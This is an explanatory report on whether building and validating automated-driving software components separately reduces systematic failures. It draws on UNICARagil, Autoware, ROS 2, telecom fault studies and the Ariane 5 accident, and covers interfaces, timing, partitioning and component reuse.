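# Modular layered software for automated driving: does building and validating components separately reduce systematic failure?

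## What is layered driving software, and what counts as a systematic failure?

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task without a human driver under set conditions, such as in a mapped city centre or on a motorway in dry weather. The software has to monitor the road, predict what other road users will do, choose a path, and steer and brake to follow it. For more than two decades, most developers gave these jobs to separate parts of the software and connected the parts through carefully specified interfaces (Nebot and Berrio Perez, *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, 2026).

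A component is a part of the software with its own function and defined interfaces. Many engineers call it a "module" and the whole design "modular". A layer is a group of components at one stage of processing. An interface specifies the format, meaning and timing of the data that one component passes to another, and the errors that the receiver has to tolerate.

### The layers

As a pedestrian nears the kerb on a city street, a car's sensing layer measures light, radio echoes and the car's own motion, and produces raw data: camera images, radar returns, and distance points from lidar, a laser scanner. Perception turns that data into a list of objects, each with a type, position and speed, and identifies the area where the car could drive. A localisation component compares the same data with a map to work out the car's position. Prediction works out the paths the objects will probably follow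 over the next several seconds, including one in which the pedestrian steps into the road. Planning uses all of this to produce a trajectory, which is a path with a speed at each point. Control turns the trajectory into commands for steering, throttle and brakes, and actuation turns the commands into forces at the wheels.

Architectures divide driving software into components differently. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, lists five modules and groups prediction with decision-making. Ulbrich, Reschka and colleagues (2017), in *Towards a Functional System Architecture for Automated Vehicles*, also divide the work by time scale, from choosing a route down to holding the lane, and add a fast shortcut from perception to low-level control for reflexes. The boundaries are design choices, so whether a given failure lies inside a component or between two of them depends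 partly on where the designers put the boundaries. Their placement also affects what information is lost between components. Kapse points out that object detection typically passes on only a box and a label, and drops the surrounding scene that might have helped the planner.

In an end-to-end design, by contrast, one model, or several models trained jointly, maps sensor data to a driving path or controls. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses the term for systems with plenty of internal structure, as long as training organises that structure around the final driving behaviour, so the term no longer implies a single undivided network.

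Researchers disagree somewhat about which design is now the norm. In *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (January 2026), Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues still describe the layered design, with its functions running as separate services, as the state of the art. Nebot and Berrio Perez, writing two months later, see a decisive shift to end-to-end driving in 2024 and 2025.

According to Ullrich and colleagues, the fixed interfaces between services in a layered design let engineers secure each service on its own. They can then update one service without securing the entire system again, provided that it performs according to its specification. Ullrich and colleagues also caution that this kind of safeguarding reaches its limits once components have circular dependencies, as when the car's plan shapes its predictions of other drivers and those predictions shape the plan.

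### Three kinds of failure

Separate development and testing cannot prevent random hardware failures. Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions*, using wording from the car industry's functional safety standard, defines a random hardware failure as one that may occur unpredictably during a hardware element's lifetime and follows a probability distribution. EEMUA's *Random Hardware Failure* attributes it to degradation of the hardware. For example, a solder joint in a wheel-speed sensor cracks after six winters, and the signal disappears. Replacing the sensor fixes the fault, and a second sensor would have kept the signal available.

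A systematic failure comes from a fault in specification, design or code, and it recurs whenever the same conditions recur. Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2014), an entry in an online vocabulary for electrical engineering, defines it as a failure that follows deterministically from a cause that can be removed only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the documentation. Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2015), a separate entry, adds that the failure can be reproduced by applying the same conditions again. Suppose a programmer swaps two values in a planner's table of priorities, so that the car takes right of way at a certain type of junction where it should yield. Every car with that release will do so at every such junction. Replacing the computer or adding a spare that runs the same code will not prevent the failure.

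A car can also do something dangerous when nothing has broken and the code works as intended. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), the standard for these cases, calls the underlying weakness a functional insufficiency. It gives the example of an automatic emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard on a highway. The insufficiency is the limited accuracy of perception, and the triggering condition is whatever made this sign look like a vehicle. The specification can also be insufficient. If it omits an uncommon road sign from those the system must handle, the system cannot handle that sign, however good the code is.

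Systematic failures and functional insufficiencies can overlap. ISO 21448 notes that the insufficiencies it covers could be read as systematic faults, but it keeps the two separate because their remedies differ. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard, assumes that the intended function is safe and covers departures from it, while ISO 21448 addresses whether the intended function was good enough. Electropedia's 2015 entry makes the distinction less clear because it says a systematic failure can originate in the specification.

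An assessment of layered software should include functional insufficiencies as well as coding errors. They too recur when the same conditions recur, and ISO 21448 singles out machine learning, which modern perception relies on heavily, as an area where they matter. A count restricted to coding errors would leave out a detector that misses pedestrians at dusk.

### How deterministic software can have a failure probability

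If a program always does the same thing with the same input, it seems odd to say that it fails with a probability of one in ten thousand. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) recall that some software experts argued thirty years earlier that "reliability" means nothing for software because software fails systematically.

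The answer is that the uncertainty lies in the inputs. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, set it out with a simple model. Call every situation that the program may have to deal with a demand, and collect all possible demands in a set $D$. Some of them the program handles wrongly, and these form the failure set $D_F$. Nothing about $D_F$ is random, because the code fixes it. But nobody knows which demand the world will present next, so each demand $d$ has a probability $p(d)$, and the probability of failure on demand is the total probability of the bad ones:

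$$\text{pfd} = \sum_{d \in D_F} p(d)$$

A detector might always miss a person in dark clothes in front of a dark hedge at dusk. If one pedestrian encounter in 50,000 looks like that in one town, and the detector has no other weakness, its failure probability there is 1 in 50,000. In a town with more hedges, it might be 1 in 5,000 with the same code. Littlewood and colleagues therefore insist that a reliability figure always applies to a program in a particular environment. In this model, a fault is the set of demands in $D_F$ that the program would handle correctly once the fault was repaired. So its size depends on traffic as much as on code, and a mistake that looks trivial to its programmer may cause failures in a common situation.

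What a program does may depend on everything it has taken in so far, so in this model the "same input" means the same demand, which is a whole sequence of readings and not a single camera frame. Littlewood and colleagues also note that software failures are often hard to reproduce in practice, because they depend on things that are hard to observe, such as what other programs on the same computer were doing at the time. A driving computer runs many programs at once, so its failures may be hard to reproduce for this reason.

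Once a failure probability makes sense, testers can put a bound on it. Bishop and colleagues give a standard figure of 4,602 demands without a failure to support 99 percent confidence that the program fails less than once in a thousand demands. That holds only if each kind of demand occurs as often in testing as in real use, and if the testers recognise every failure. Because a fix can introduce a new fault, Littlewood and colleagues describe the conservative approach as treating a repaired program as new and counting only the failure-free running since the last change. If that rule is applied to a whole car, every update to any component resets the count to zero, so developers would like to restart it only for the component that changed.

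### Verification, validation and the levels of testing

*Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2018) uses "verification" to mean checking whether the implemented system fulfils the requirements its developers specified earlier. Validation means checking whether meeting those requirements makes the car safe enough. ISO 21448 describes it as the assurance, based on examination and tests, that the car will meet its acceptance criteria with sufficient confidence. One such criterion might be a maximum number of incidents per hour. People in the field often use "validated" more loosely, for anything that has passed a test.

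One of the standard's examples shows how verification and validation can give different results. An adaptive cruise control keeps a set gap to the car ahead. If its specification is incomplete about the size of that gap, the finished product can satisfy every written requirement and still follow too closely. It would pass verification, but validation should reveal the problem.

This makes "validating a component" a slightly awkward idea, because ISO 21448 defines both hazards and the intended function at the level of the vehicle. A pedestrian detector has no accident rate of its own, so it is tested against a requirement derived from what the car needs, perhaps a maximum share of missed pedestrians at 50 metres. Testers can verify that the detector meets that limit, but they have to consider the whole car to judge whether the limit is right.

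Developers test at several levels. Steimle, Menzel and Maurer (2021), in *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches*, take four from ISO 26262:

| Level | What the testers have in front of them | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | the smallest piece of software | a routine that computes braking distance |
| Component | one or more units that form a separable part | the pedestrian detector |
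| Integrated system | components joined together, from sensor to actuator | camera, detector, planner and brakes on a test bench |
| Vehicle | the complete car | a prototype on a track or a public road |

Steimle and colleagues draw on earlier work on urban test vehicles to argue that a design must be modular to be tested in the necessary depth, because only then can engineers develop, commission and test the parts separately. This is sensible, but it concerns what modularity permits in testing at the lower levels. Testing at the upper levels is still necessary, and ISO 21448 has separate clauses for verifying sensing, planning algorithms and actuation, followed by another for the integrated system.

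### Two meanings of "independent"

Advocates of layered software use "independent" to describe how teams work on components, while safety engineers use it to describe the separate ways a car should have of detecting a pedestrian. These two meanings have little to do with each other, and confusing them leads to bad arguments.

In a layered design, different teams build components with different jobs, such as perception and planning, and the car needs both. If perception misreads a red light as green, the planner will plan a path through the intersection even if it works perfectly. The vocabulary in the second edition of ISO 26262 (ISO, 2018) defines a failure in one element that causes a failure in another as a cascading failure.

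In a redundant design, different teams build components that do the same job. For example, one team might build a pedestrian detector that uses camera images while another builds one that uses lidar, so that one can catch what the other misses. Software engineers call this general approach design diversity. The teams usually work without direct contact, in the hope that they will make different mistakes. The arrangement is still vulnerable to common-cause failures, in which a single event or root cause, such as a fog bank or an error in the specification both teams received, makes both components fail.

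Separate teams are only a means of achieving independence. Littlewood and colleagues complain in a footnote about the "profligate" use of "independent" in this literature, and point out that the word's only formal definition is the statistical one. Two components fail independently if the probability that both fail equals the product of their separate failure probabilities. The ISO 26262 vocabulary, as Ansys reproduces it, does little to clarify the term, because its entry for "independence" covers both the absence of dependent failures and the organisational separation of the parties doing the work.

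Statistical independence between failures makes redundant components safer, but it doesn't help a chain in which every component must work. If two redundant components each fail in one situation out of 1,000, and their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million situations. If they always fail in the same situations, the second adds nothing. When the same two components form a chain, a failure in either one is enough to make the chain fail. This happens about twice in 1,000 situations if the failures are independent, but only once in 1,000 if they always coincide. Independence therefore makes the chain fail slightly more often, so any safety benefit from building layers separately has to come from something else, such as better components or more thorough tests.

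### The claim in testable form

The claim that modular software is safer can be tested only if we specify what it is safer than. If the alternative is the same layered software tested only on the complete car, the claim is modest. It means that component tests find faults that vehicle tests would miss, or find them sooner or for less money. A much stronger claim is that after an update, testing only the changed component lets through no more failures than retesting the whole car. The last alternative is an end-to-end design for the same roads. Direct evidence for this comparison is thin, and Kapse reports a clear gap in comprehensive studies of the two approaches.

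The choice of failures to count matters just as much. The right measure of whether building and validating components separately reduces systematic failure is the rate of systematic failures in the assembled car, per kilometre driven under stated conditions. That rate should include integration failures, which arise from how components work together, as well as functional insufficiencies. If only failures inside components were counted, a method that improved each component but let more mismatched interfaces reach the road would look like a success. The number of faults that component tests catch is also a poor measure, since it gives little information about the faults that remain.

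The claim is that, for the same driving task, conditions and budget, a team that develops and validates its components separately will put a car on the road with fewer systematic failures per kilometre than a team that relies on testing the whole car or trains an end-to-end design. Under this claim, the advantage remains after an update even if the team tests only the component it changed.

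## How does a service-oriented driving stack work, from sensor to brake?

Whether a team can change one component without changing the rest of the car depends on what the components pass to each other and how the software connects them. In a service-oriented architecture, each function runs as a separate program, or service, that receives some kinds of data and outputs others. The pedestrian detector and the planner might be separate services, for example, and they can run on different computers.

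UNICARagil, a German research project that began in 2018, is a useful example because its developers built four driverless prototypes without starting from an existing car. TU Darmstadt's *UNICARagil* lists fully service-oriented, and therefore updatable, software among the project's core elements. It adds that interface designers had to consider testing at the interfaces from the start.

van Kempen, Woopen and Eckstein (2021), in *UNICARagil*, describe how the vehicles divide the work among their computers. A sensor module at each corner has its own computer, which detects objects. A central computer, the "cerebrum", combines the results from the four modules and plans the drive. Another, the "brainstem", makes the wheels follow the plan and can bring the vehicle to a safe halt. Every wheel has its own motor, brake, steering and control computer.

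### How services exchange messages

Many research vehicles use ROS 2, the second version of the Robot Operating System, which despite its name is a set of tools for connecting robot software. A component publishes messages on a named channel, called a topic, and every component that subscribes to the topic receives them. A pedestrian detector, for example, needs no list of recipients, so a developer can add a component that records detected pedestrians without changing the detector's code.

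ROS 2 also lets one component send a request to another and wait for the answer, an exchange it confusingly calls a "service". It uses the Data Distribution Service (DDS), a communication standard, to carry its messages without a central hub (Zacchi, Clementi and Mata, 2025, *APIKS*). In the original ROS, a central process called the master kept an index of all components, although messages travelled directly between them.

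Operating-system scheduling and network traffic affect when a message arrives and when the receiving program can read it. Zacchi and colleagues credit ROS 2 with built-in deterministic message delivery, which is an overstatement for a whole driving computer.

### One pedestrian, from kerb to brake

Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb 18 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. The sensing layer publishes only measurements, without grouping them into objects or labelling any of them as a person. *A Software Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles* (Rosero, Gomes and colleagues, 2020) used a simulated lidar that produced about 500,000 points per second in 20 sweeps, or 25,000 per sweep. Each point has three coordinates relative to the sensor. If the beams are evenly spaced, only about a dozen points in each sweep land on a pedestrian at that distance.

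*Automation of the UNICARagil Vehicles* (Buchholz, Gies and colleagues, 2020) describes how the vehicles' detectors group sensor points into objects. The lidar detector sorts its points into upright columns, and a neural network turns these into boxes, each with a class, position, orientation and size. The radar detector sorts its points into cars, trucks, bikes, pedestrians and clutter, then uses a rule of thumb to pass on only the most relevant objects. The boxes describe a single instant and don't link a pedestrian to the same pedestrian in the previous sweep.

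The tracker makes that connection by matching detections over time. The resulting track adds a velocity and an estimated probability that the object exists. The cerebrum merges the tracks from all four sensor modules and keeps those whose probability exceeds a threshold. If a parked van hides most of the pedestrian, the probability may stay below the threshold, and the planner will receive no track of the pedestrian. UNICARagil has a partial safeguard in its occupancy grid, a map of small cells, each with a probability of being occupied. The grid can show an obstacle that never became a track, though it does not identify the obstacle as a person.

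Prediction adds possible futures. Autoware's *Perception*, part of the documentation for a widely used open-source driving stack, lists every field in the message that the planner receives. For the pedestrian, it includes:

- an identifier and a probability that the object exists
- one or more classes, such as pedestrian or bicycle, with a probability for each
- the current position, velocity and acceleration, with estimates of their uncertainty
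- a shape and its dimensions
- one or more predicted paths, each with a time step and a confidence value.

The message includes an uncertainty estimate for the pedestrian's current position but not for future positions. Each predicted path has one confidence value for its whole length. The message also has no field for whether the pedestrian is looking at a phone, and it cannot express that the pedestrian will cross only if the car slows down.

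UNICARagil plans in two steps. First, a decision component applies rules that are each active only in one type of traffic situation. The rule for pedestrians near crosswalks triggers a stop if a pedestrian's predicted path leads onto the crosswalk. It does not cover a pedestrian who steps out halfway down the block, so the trajectory planner handles that case. This planner calculates where the car could drive at each moment of the next five seconds. It narrows that area if the car can get past an obstacle and cuts it off in front of the obstacle if the car cannot.

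The planner then looks for a trajectory that balances smoothness, speed and position on the road, and repeats the calculation five to ten times per second. It penalizes leaving the drivable area much more heavily than discomfort, but does not rule it out.

The trajectory that reaches the brainstem is a sequence of positions, speeds and accelerations, and it contains no information about the pedestrian. The controller converts it into drive, brake and steering commands for each wheel. The trajectory for stopping at a red light can be identical to the one for stopping for a pedestrian. If the wheels slip on wet leaves, the controller can try to return to the planned trajectory, but it has no information about what lies beyond the planned stopping point.

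Discarding detail at each step keeps the later components manageable, but designers have to choose carefully what to discard. In the architecture that Ulbrich and colleagues developed at TU Braunschweig, perception can use a map to improve its estimates, because road users tend to move along lanes and paths. They insist that the original tracks remain available alongside the improved ones, so that the car does not hit somebody who is breaking the rules.

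### How an orchestrator connects the services

UNICARagil developed its own communication software, the Automotive Service-oriented Architecture (ASOA). Each service lists the data it needs, called requirements, and the data it provides, called guarantees. For example, the tracker requires detections and guarantees tracks. A separate program, the orchestrator, matches requirements to guarantees while the vehicle is running and starts or pauses services as needed.

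The services contain no information about the vehicle as a whole. Kampmann (2023), in *A dynamic service-oriented software architecture for the automotive domain*, argues that this makes updates easier, because a change to the architecture requires changes to the orchestrator but not necessarily to the other services. Kampmann distinguishes functional orchestration, which sets the operating mode and data flow, from resource orchestration, which assigns services to computers to save power and time.

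UNICARagil's fallback system runs a simpler set of sensors and programs all the time, ready to stop the vehicle if, say, the main perception system fails completely. The emergency trajectory has the same specification as a normal one, so the vehicle can switch from one to the other while moving. The same controller follows both, and Buchholz and colleagues point out that the project did not have to develop a separate one for emergencies.

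Matching services automatically takes more than checking that they handle the same kind of data. Beerwerth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-Based Orchestration of Service-Oriented Model-Based Control Systems*, built on ASOA and tested their orchestrator on three connected water tanks. It treats a requirement and a guarantee as compatible if they have the same "functionality type", a label for the kind of data. But a controller that needs five values to describe the state of the tanks cannot work with a filter that supplies three, so they had to add a rule about model complexity. Their earlier orchestrator could automatically replace a service with the newest one of the same type, though they concede that newer services do not always perform better. In a car, this policy would let an update replace an existing service just because it was newer.

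Choosing services at run time also increases the number of combinations to test. Four filters and four controllers can form up to 16 pairs, before counting other components. UNICARagil restricts the choice to a few operating modes: automated driving, manual driving, remote control and safe halt. The vehicle has to be stationary to change mode, except when switching to safe halt. A short list of known configurations is an advantage for safety testing, although *Computation-Accuracy Trade-Off in Service-Oriented Model-Based Control* (2026) treats an earlier reliance on predefined scenarios as a limitation to overcome.

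APIKS, a framework from the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich, has a "mode manager" with a similar role. When the car detects roadworks, the manager can request a planner designed for them. It can also bypass the planner for emergency braking. Zacchi and colleagues demonstrated the roadworks function in a simulator. Their example shows that the planning behaviour can change while the interface stays the same, but a simulation does not establish that the result is safe on a road.

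### Where other stacks put the boundaries

Autoware and Apollo are the best-known open-source stacks for full-size vehicles. Because their code is open, researchers can study their bugs. Autoware runs on ROS 2. A foundation manages its core components, and a wider community maintains others built on top of them. Apollo, from the Chinese company Baidu, has a similar range of components for perception, prediction, planning and control. It uses Baidu's messaging software, Cyber RT, which is a publish-subscribe system like ROS 2. Some of Apollo's functions depend on cloud services whose code is not public.

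Autoware places prediction inside perception, whereas many designs treat it as a separate layer or as part of planning. One of Autoware's newer planners, which uses a diffusion model (a type of generative neural network), bypasses the prediction step and uses the tracks directly. Improving the predictor would therefore help the planners that use predicted paths, but not this one.

Data can also flow backwards. Autoware's planner sends the chosen route to the traffic-light component, which uses it to work out which lights matter. Ulbrich and colleagues separate perception from planning more strictly. In their architecture, perception produces a "scene", a description of the surroundings that does not depend on where the car is going, and planning selects the parts that matter for its goal. Testers can therefore check a scene without knowing the route, whereas they need to supply a plausible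 route to test Autoware's traffic-light component properly.

AROLA, a framework for scale-model racing cars, has eight layers connected almost entirely by standard ROS 2 messages, so that other teams can replace a component without learning a new format (Shihata, Abdelazim and Hussein, 2026, *AROLA*). Before a 2025 competition, the researchers swapped in three controllers and chose the one with the fastest lap. The car finished third. The trial is good evidence that standard interfaces make components easy to swap, but it covered little beyond controllers and did not measure safety margins. Shihata and colleagues also acknowledge that errors in perception or localisation can still spread to planning and control.

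### The four parts of an interface

Common tools check the four parts of an interface very unevenly.

| Part | Example for the pedestrian | What tools check automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Format | The class is a whole number and the position has three coordinates | Message types, as a matter of routine |
| Meaning | The position is relative to the map, not the car | Very little |
| Timing | The measurement is at most 100 milliseconds old | Delays and gaps, if developers set limits |
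| Permitted errors | The position is wrong by at most 30 centimetres | Little, except in purpose-built monitors |

A subscriber to a ROS 2 topic must use the topic's message type to read it. UNICARagil went further with a design tool that compares the requirements and guarantees of all components, including their needs for computing power, cooling and electricity. According to van Kempen and colleagues, the tool notifies the people responsible when two components conflict or a requirement is unmet. The project needed this help because its integration and test plan for the four vehicles had 350 tasks with more than 600 dependencies between them.

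Formats also change. The change log in ROS's *autoware_perception_msgs* lists 13 releases of Autoware's perception messages between May 2024 and May 2026. A release may leave a given message unchanged, but teams that work separately still have to track which version they are using.

Two components can use the same message fields but interpret them differently. ROS Index's *autoware_perception_objects_converter* describes a small program that turns Autoware's detected-object messages into predicted-object messages. This helps connect components, but a planner then cannot determine from the message type alone whether a predictor has processed the data. In *New perception architecture*, an online discussion among developers, one contributor complained that a message type had collected so much algorithm-specific data that it was hard to define the interface. The developers had not resolved which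 fields detection should fill in and which it should leave to tracking.

A similar problem can arise because UNICARagil's planner and controller use different estimates of the vehicle's position. If one estimate is 20 centimetres to the left of the other, the controller will steer to correct an error that does not exist. This can happen even when both estimates have the right format and each is accurate enough for its own purpose. Buchholz and colleagues added a service to remove the offset.

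**Timing.** At 50 km/h, a car travels 13.9 metres per second. In 300 milliseconds it covers

$$13.9 \times 0.3 \approx 4.2 \text{ metres.}$$

Suppose the planner receives a track that puts the pedestrian 18 metres ahead, but the measurement is 300 milliseconds old. The real gap is now 13.8 metres. A car that brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, needs

$$\frac{13.9^2}{2 \times 7} \approx 13.8 \text{ metres}$$

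to stop from that speed. A planner that treats the old track as current will plan to stop with 4.2 metres to spare, and the car will in fact stop with almost nothing to spare. Any further delay in the controller or the brakes means a collision.

Delays of this size build up easily. A lidar that sweeps 20 times per second takes 50 milliseconds per sweep. If the planner runs five times per second, the car follows each trajectory for 200 milliseconds. Detection and tracking also take time. Replacing a component can change the delay without changing any of the messages. The three controllers that Shihata and colleagues compared took 12, 18 and 42 milliseconds. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 40 centimetres in the time that separates the fastest from the slowest.

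The time stamp in Autoware's message lets the planner correct for the delay, but only if all components use it in the same way. If perception converts the pedestrian's position into map coordinates using the car's position at the moment of measurement, the planner only has to correct for the pedestrian's own movement, about 40 centimetres at walking pace. If perception uses the car's latest position instead, the coordinates already contain the 4.2-metre error, even though the message looks normal.

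ROS 2 has quality-of-service settings that can flag late messages, but developers have to choose the limits. *Multi-Staged Framework for Safety Analysis of Offloaded Services* (Dehler, Schumann and colleagues, 2025) uses such limits for cars that run some of their computing on a roadside server. The framework monitors the delay of each remote service and the time between its messages. If either exceeds its maximum, the car switches back to its own version of the service.

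**Permitted errors.** Autoware's message can include uncertainty estimates, but the format does not limit the uncertainty or ensure that the estimates are right. A detector can report a position confidently and still be wrong by a metre. Ulbrich and colleagues use colours in their architecture diagrams to show which errors can affect each piece of data, such as those from the sensors or from an outdated map. The diagrams help engineers decide what a component has to tolerate, but they do not stop a bad message in a moving car.

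Missing objects are the hardest errors to check, because an object list that omits a pedestrian can still be well formed. Dehler and colleagues can catch invented objects by matching the server's tracks to the car's own detections and measuring the distance between the best matches. Looking for detections without a matching track is a less reliable way to find missing objects, because those detections may be false. Dehler and colleagues therefore check the planned trajectory and reject it if it runs through a detection or an occupied grid cell. This can prevent a collision with a pedestrian the server missed, provided the car's own sensors detected them.

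## Why would building and testing components separately prevent failures?

Clear interfaces let a team replace a planner or a detector without rewriting the rest of the car's software, but that alone does not make the car fail less often. People who expect building and testing components separately to reduce failures have several reasons, and evidence for one is often irrelevant to the others.

The UNICARagil researchers had about 32 million euros of German public money to test the idea. According to TU Darmstadt, they planned to verify driving skills on individual modules as part of an alternative to elaborate tests of pre-series cars. In TU Braunschweig's *Fully automated and driverless*, project coordinator Lutz Eckstein calls the goal an "agile updateable and expandable architecture".

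Two companies make a similar case. In *Compound AI* (2026), Agarwal, General Motors' director of onboard autonomy, writes that modular systems are strong on safety because they rely on "certifiable modules that can be independently verified". Agarwal also thinks they cope poorly with rare situations, and prefers a compound design that keeps readable perception outputs inside a jointly trained system. Mobileye argues in *What are some common misconceptions in the AV industry?* (2026) that its clearly defined components make the AI's behaviour "explainable, tunable, and designed for validation". Both companies have a commercial interest in the designs they favour, and neither article gives a failure rate.

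### A small component is easier to specify and test

Testers might wait weeks on the road to see how a planner responds when a pedestrian's track disappears for half a second and then returns. On a test bench, they can feed the planner 10,000 versions of this event overnight, each with a different distance, speed and gap. Reviewers can also read one component's specification more closely than the whole car's.

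If this argument is right, separate tests should leave fewer faults in a component than the same effort spent on testing the complete car. Some of the most detailed data on component testing comes from telephone networks. Galinac Grbac, Runeson and Huljenić (2013), in *A Second Replicated Quantitative Analysis of Fault Distributions in Complex Software Systems*, studied five releases of Ericsson's software for mobile switching centres. Each release had 71 to 302 sampled modules and roughly 1,500 to 5,400 faults. Local teams first tested their modules in simulated environments, then a separate centre integrated them and tested the system.

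The modules with the most faults in the local tests also tended to have the most in the system tests, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.96. Finding many faults in a component test therefore suggests that more remain, which helps testers decide where to look harder. In each release, the worst fifth of the modules contained 63 to 80 percent of the faults found before release, but no more than 32 percent of the code. The local tests may have removed a large share of the faults in every module, but the correlations don't show how large.

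An earlier study of Ericsson software, by Fenton and Ohlsson, suggests the opposite. In the two releases it covered, modules with no faults after release had contained 93 and 77 percent of the faults found before release. In the five later releases that Galinac Grbac and colleagues studied, the figure was between 2 and 26 percent, although they could count only faults from tests at customers' sites and not from normal operation. Neither study accounted for how much effort testers spent on each module, which could explain much of the difference.

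Making modules smaller does not seem to reduce faults by itself. Galinac Grbac and colleagues found almost no relation between a module's length and its faults per line of code, with a slight tendency for smaller modules to have more. Their sample included only new or modified modules with reported faults, so this is weak evidence about modules in general, but it gives no reason to expect that splitting the same code into shorter pieces will remove faults.

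Component tests are also limited by the inputs that testers supply. A planner tested alone needs a substitute for the tracker. If the substitute never loses track of a pedestrian, the planner can pass every test without facing the situation that the testers wanted to examine.

### Partitions keep a fault from spreading

Several components often share a computer. If a program that records pedestrian tracks gets stuck in an endless loop, it may use up the processor time that the planner needs to stop the car. ISO 26262 uses the term "freedom from interference" for the absence of cascading failures between components that could violate a safety requirement. Engineers try to achieve it by partitioning whatever the components share:

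- **Memory:** The hardware checks each attempt to write data and blocks any that falls outside the component's own region.
- **Computing time:** The operating system gives each component a time budget and interrupts it when the budget runs out. The endless loop then stops only the recorder.
- **Communication:** Limits on each sender keep a faulty component from flooding the network. Counters and checksums let receivers notice lost, repeated or corrupted messages.

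Timing requirements are harder to meet when the components run on several connected computers. TU Braunschweig worked on methods for ensuring that UNICARagil's vehicles meet their safety requirements on timing.

This argument for separate components is the easiest to check. Engineers can make the recorder loop forever, write to random addresses and flood the network, then measure whether the planner still meets its deadlines. A missed deadline means the partitions have failed. If the planner meets them all, the team has good reason to update the recorder without repeating all the planner's timing tests.

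But partitions do not catch a wrong message that arrives on time and in the right format. If the tracker reports that a pedestrian is on the pavement when they are in the road, the car may fail to stop even though every partition works correctly. Partitions also reduce the available computing capacity, because one component often cannot use time reserved for another.

### Visible outputs help engineers and monitors

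After a near miss with a pedestrian, engineers can replay the recording and check the detected boxes, the tracks, the predicted paths and the trajectory in turn. If the software tracked the pedestrian but planned a trajectory through their position, the engineers can start by examining prediction and planning. Agarwal likewise credits structured outputs with "clearer attribution when something goes wrong". Ullrich and colleagues think the lack of layers for validation and interpretation in undivided, AI-only designs makes existing safety concerns worse.

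Monitors can use the same outputs during a drive. Dehler and colleagues built a check that rejects a trajectory if it passes through an occupied grid cell. The check works only because both the trajectory and the grid are available to compare.

Researchers could measure both benefits. They could give two groups of engineers the same failures, show only one group the intermediate outputs, and compare how often each group finds the cause and how often the failure returns after the repair. For monitors, they could measure the share of dangerous trajectories the monitors stop and how often they brake unnecessarily.

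Engineers can inspect a component's output and still miss the fault, for example when an object list omits a pedestrian. Even when they know which component produced the wrong output, the mistake may be in another part of the design. A tracker that drops a half-hidden pedestrian may be correctly applying a threshold that someone else chose for the whole car.

### Proven components can serve in other vehicles

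Besides the savings, the argument for reusing components is safety: developers have had many chances to find and repair failures in a component that has driven a million kilometres, and none in a newly written one. Agarwal describes a plan for "one stack, many products", in which improvements to a general system reach every product that GM derives from it. UNICARagil used common modules in a family car, a taxi, a shuttle and a delivery vehicle. According to TU Darmstadt, the researchers wanted to approve driving on a given section of road once and apply that approval to other uses.

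Telecom data gives this argument some support. Mohagheghi and Conradi found significantly fewer faults per line in the reused components of a large telecom product. Developers had also modified those components less between releases, which may partly explain the difference. *An Empirical Study of Software Reuse vs. Defect-Density and Stability* (2004) also found that reused components in a large Ericsson system had a lower defect density and fewer defects after delivery, but a larger share of their defects fell into the most severe class. In a car, having fewer defects overall would not make up for this if the severe ones caused crashes.

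The best-known failure of reuse is the loss of the European rocket Ariane 5 on its first flight, on 4 June 1996. The fault was in its inertial reference system, a unit that measures the rocket's orientation and movement. The unit's software was practically the same as on Ariane 4, where it had worked well. Lions (1996), in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, reported the findings of the official inquiry, which reconstructed what happened:

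1. One function in the unit aligned it before launch. The function was useless after lift-off but kept running for about 40 seconds of flight, because engineers had wanted this on earlier Ariane rockets in case of a late hold in the countdown.
2. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times faster than Ariane 4. A number related to that speed became too large for the 16-bit format into which the software converted it, and the conversion caused an error.
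3. The specification required the unit to shut down its processor after any such error. The backup unit, which ran identical software, had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier.
4. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the rocket broke up.

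The developers had identified seven variables that could cause this type of error. They protected four and left the other three unprotected to limit the load on the processor. They believed these three were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. For the horizontal variable, this was true on Ariane 4's trajectory.

No test revealed the mistake, because the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification. In full-flight simulations, software models replaced the real units, partly because the engineers considered the units already fully qualified. Lions saw "a definite risk" in assuming that separate qualification or earlier use on Ariane 4 had validated them.

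Lions concluded that a ground test of the unit alone would have exposed the fault if the testers had fed it simulated Ariane 5 accelerations. That test required information about the new vehicle, which seemed less necessary because the unit had worked well in the old one. Developers could make the same mistake when they take a tracker that has worked for years in a taxi at 50 km/h and put it in a shuttle on a faster road.

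The accident also supports partitioning, because a function that was no longer needed stopped an otherwise working unit. Lions recommended confining such errors to the task in which they occur.

Before the accident, each level of testing was meant to check only what the previous level could not. According to the European Space Agency's *Ariane 501* (1996), the agency responded by adding overlap between the tests of equipment, rocket stages and the whole system. It also had engineers exchange information in both directions about how equipment behaves when it fails and how it will be used in the rocket. These precautions also make sense for reused car components, but they reduce some of the savings that make reuse attractive.

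### Outside testers may question shared assumptions

Developers who are sure that a number can never exceed a limit are unlikely to test what happens when it does. A tester from another team who doesn't share that assumption might. Lions recommended including people from outside the Ariane project in reviews of specifications, code and the documents that justify them. The reviewers were to examine the substance of the arguments, not just confirm that someone had done the checks.

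If this is right, outside testers with the same time and documents should find faults that the developers' own testers miss. Lions' recommendation is based on one accident, not on a comparison of the two groups. Ericsson's separate test centre found faults that the local teams had missed, but it tested the integrated system while they tested modules, so its results cannot show how much using different testers contributed.

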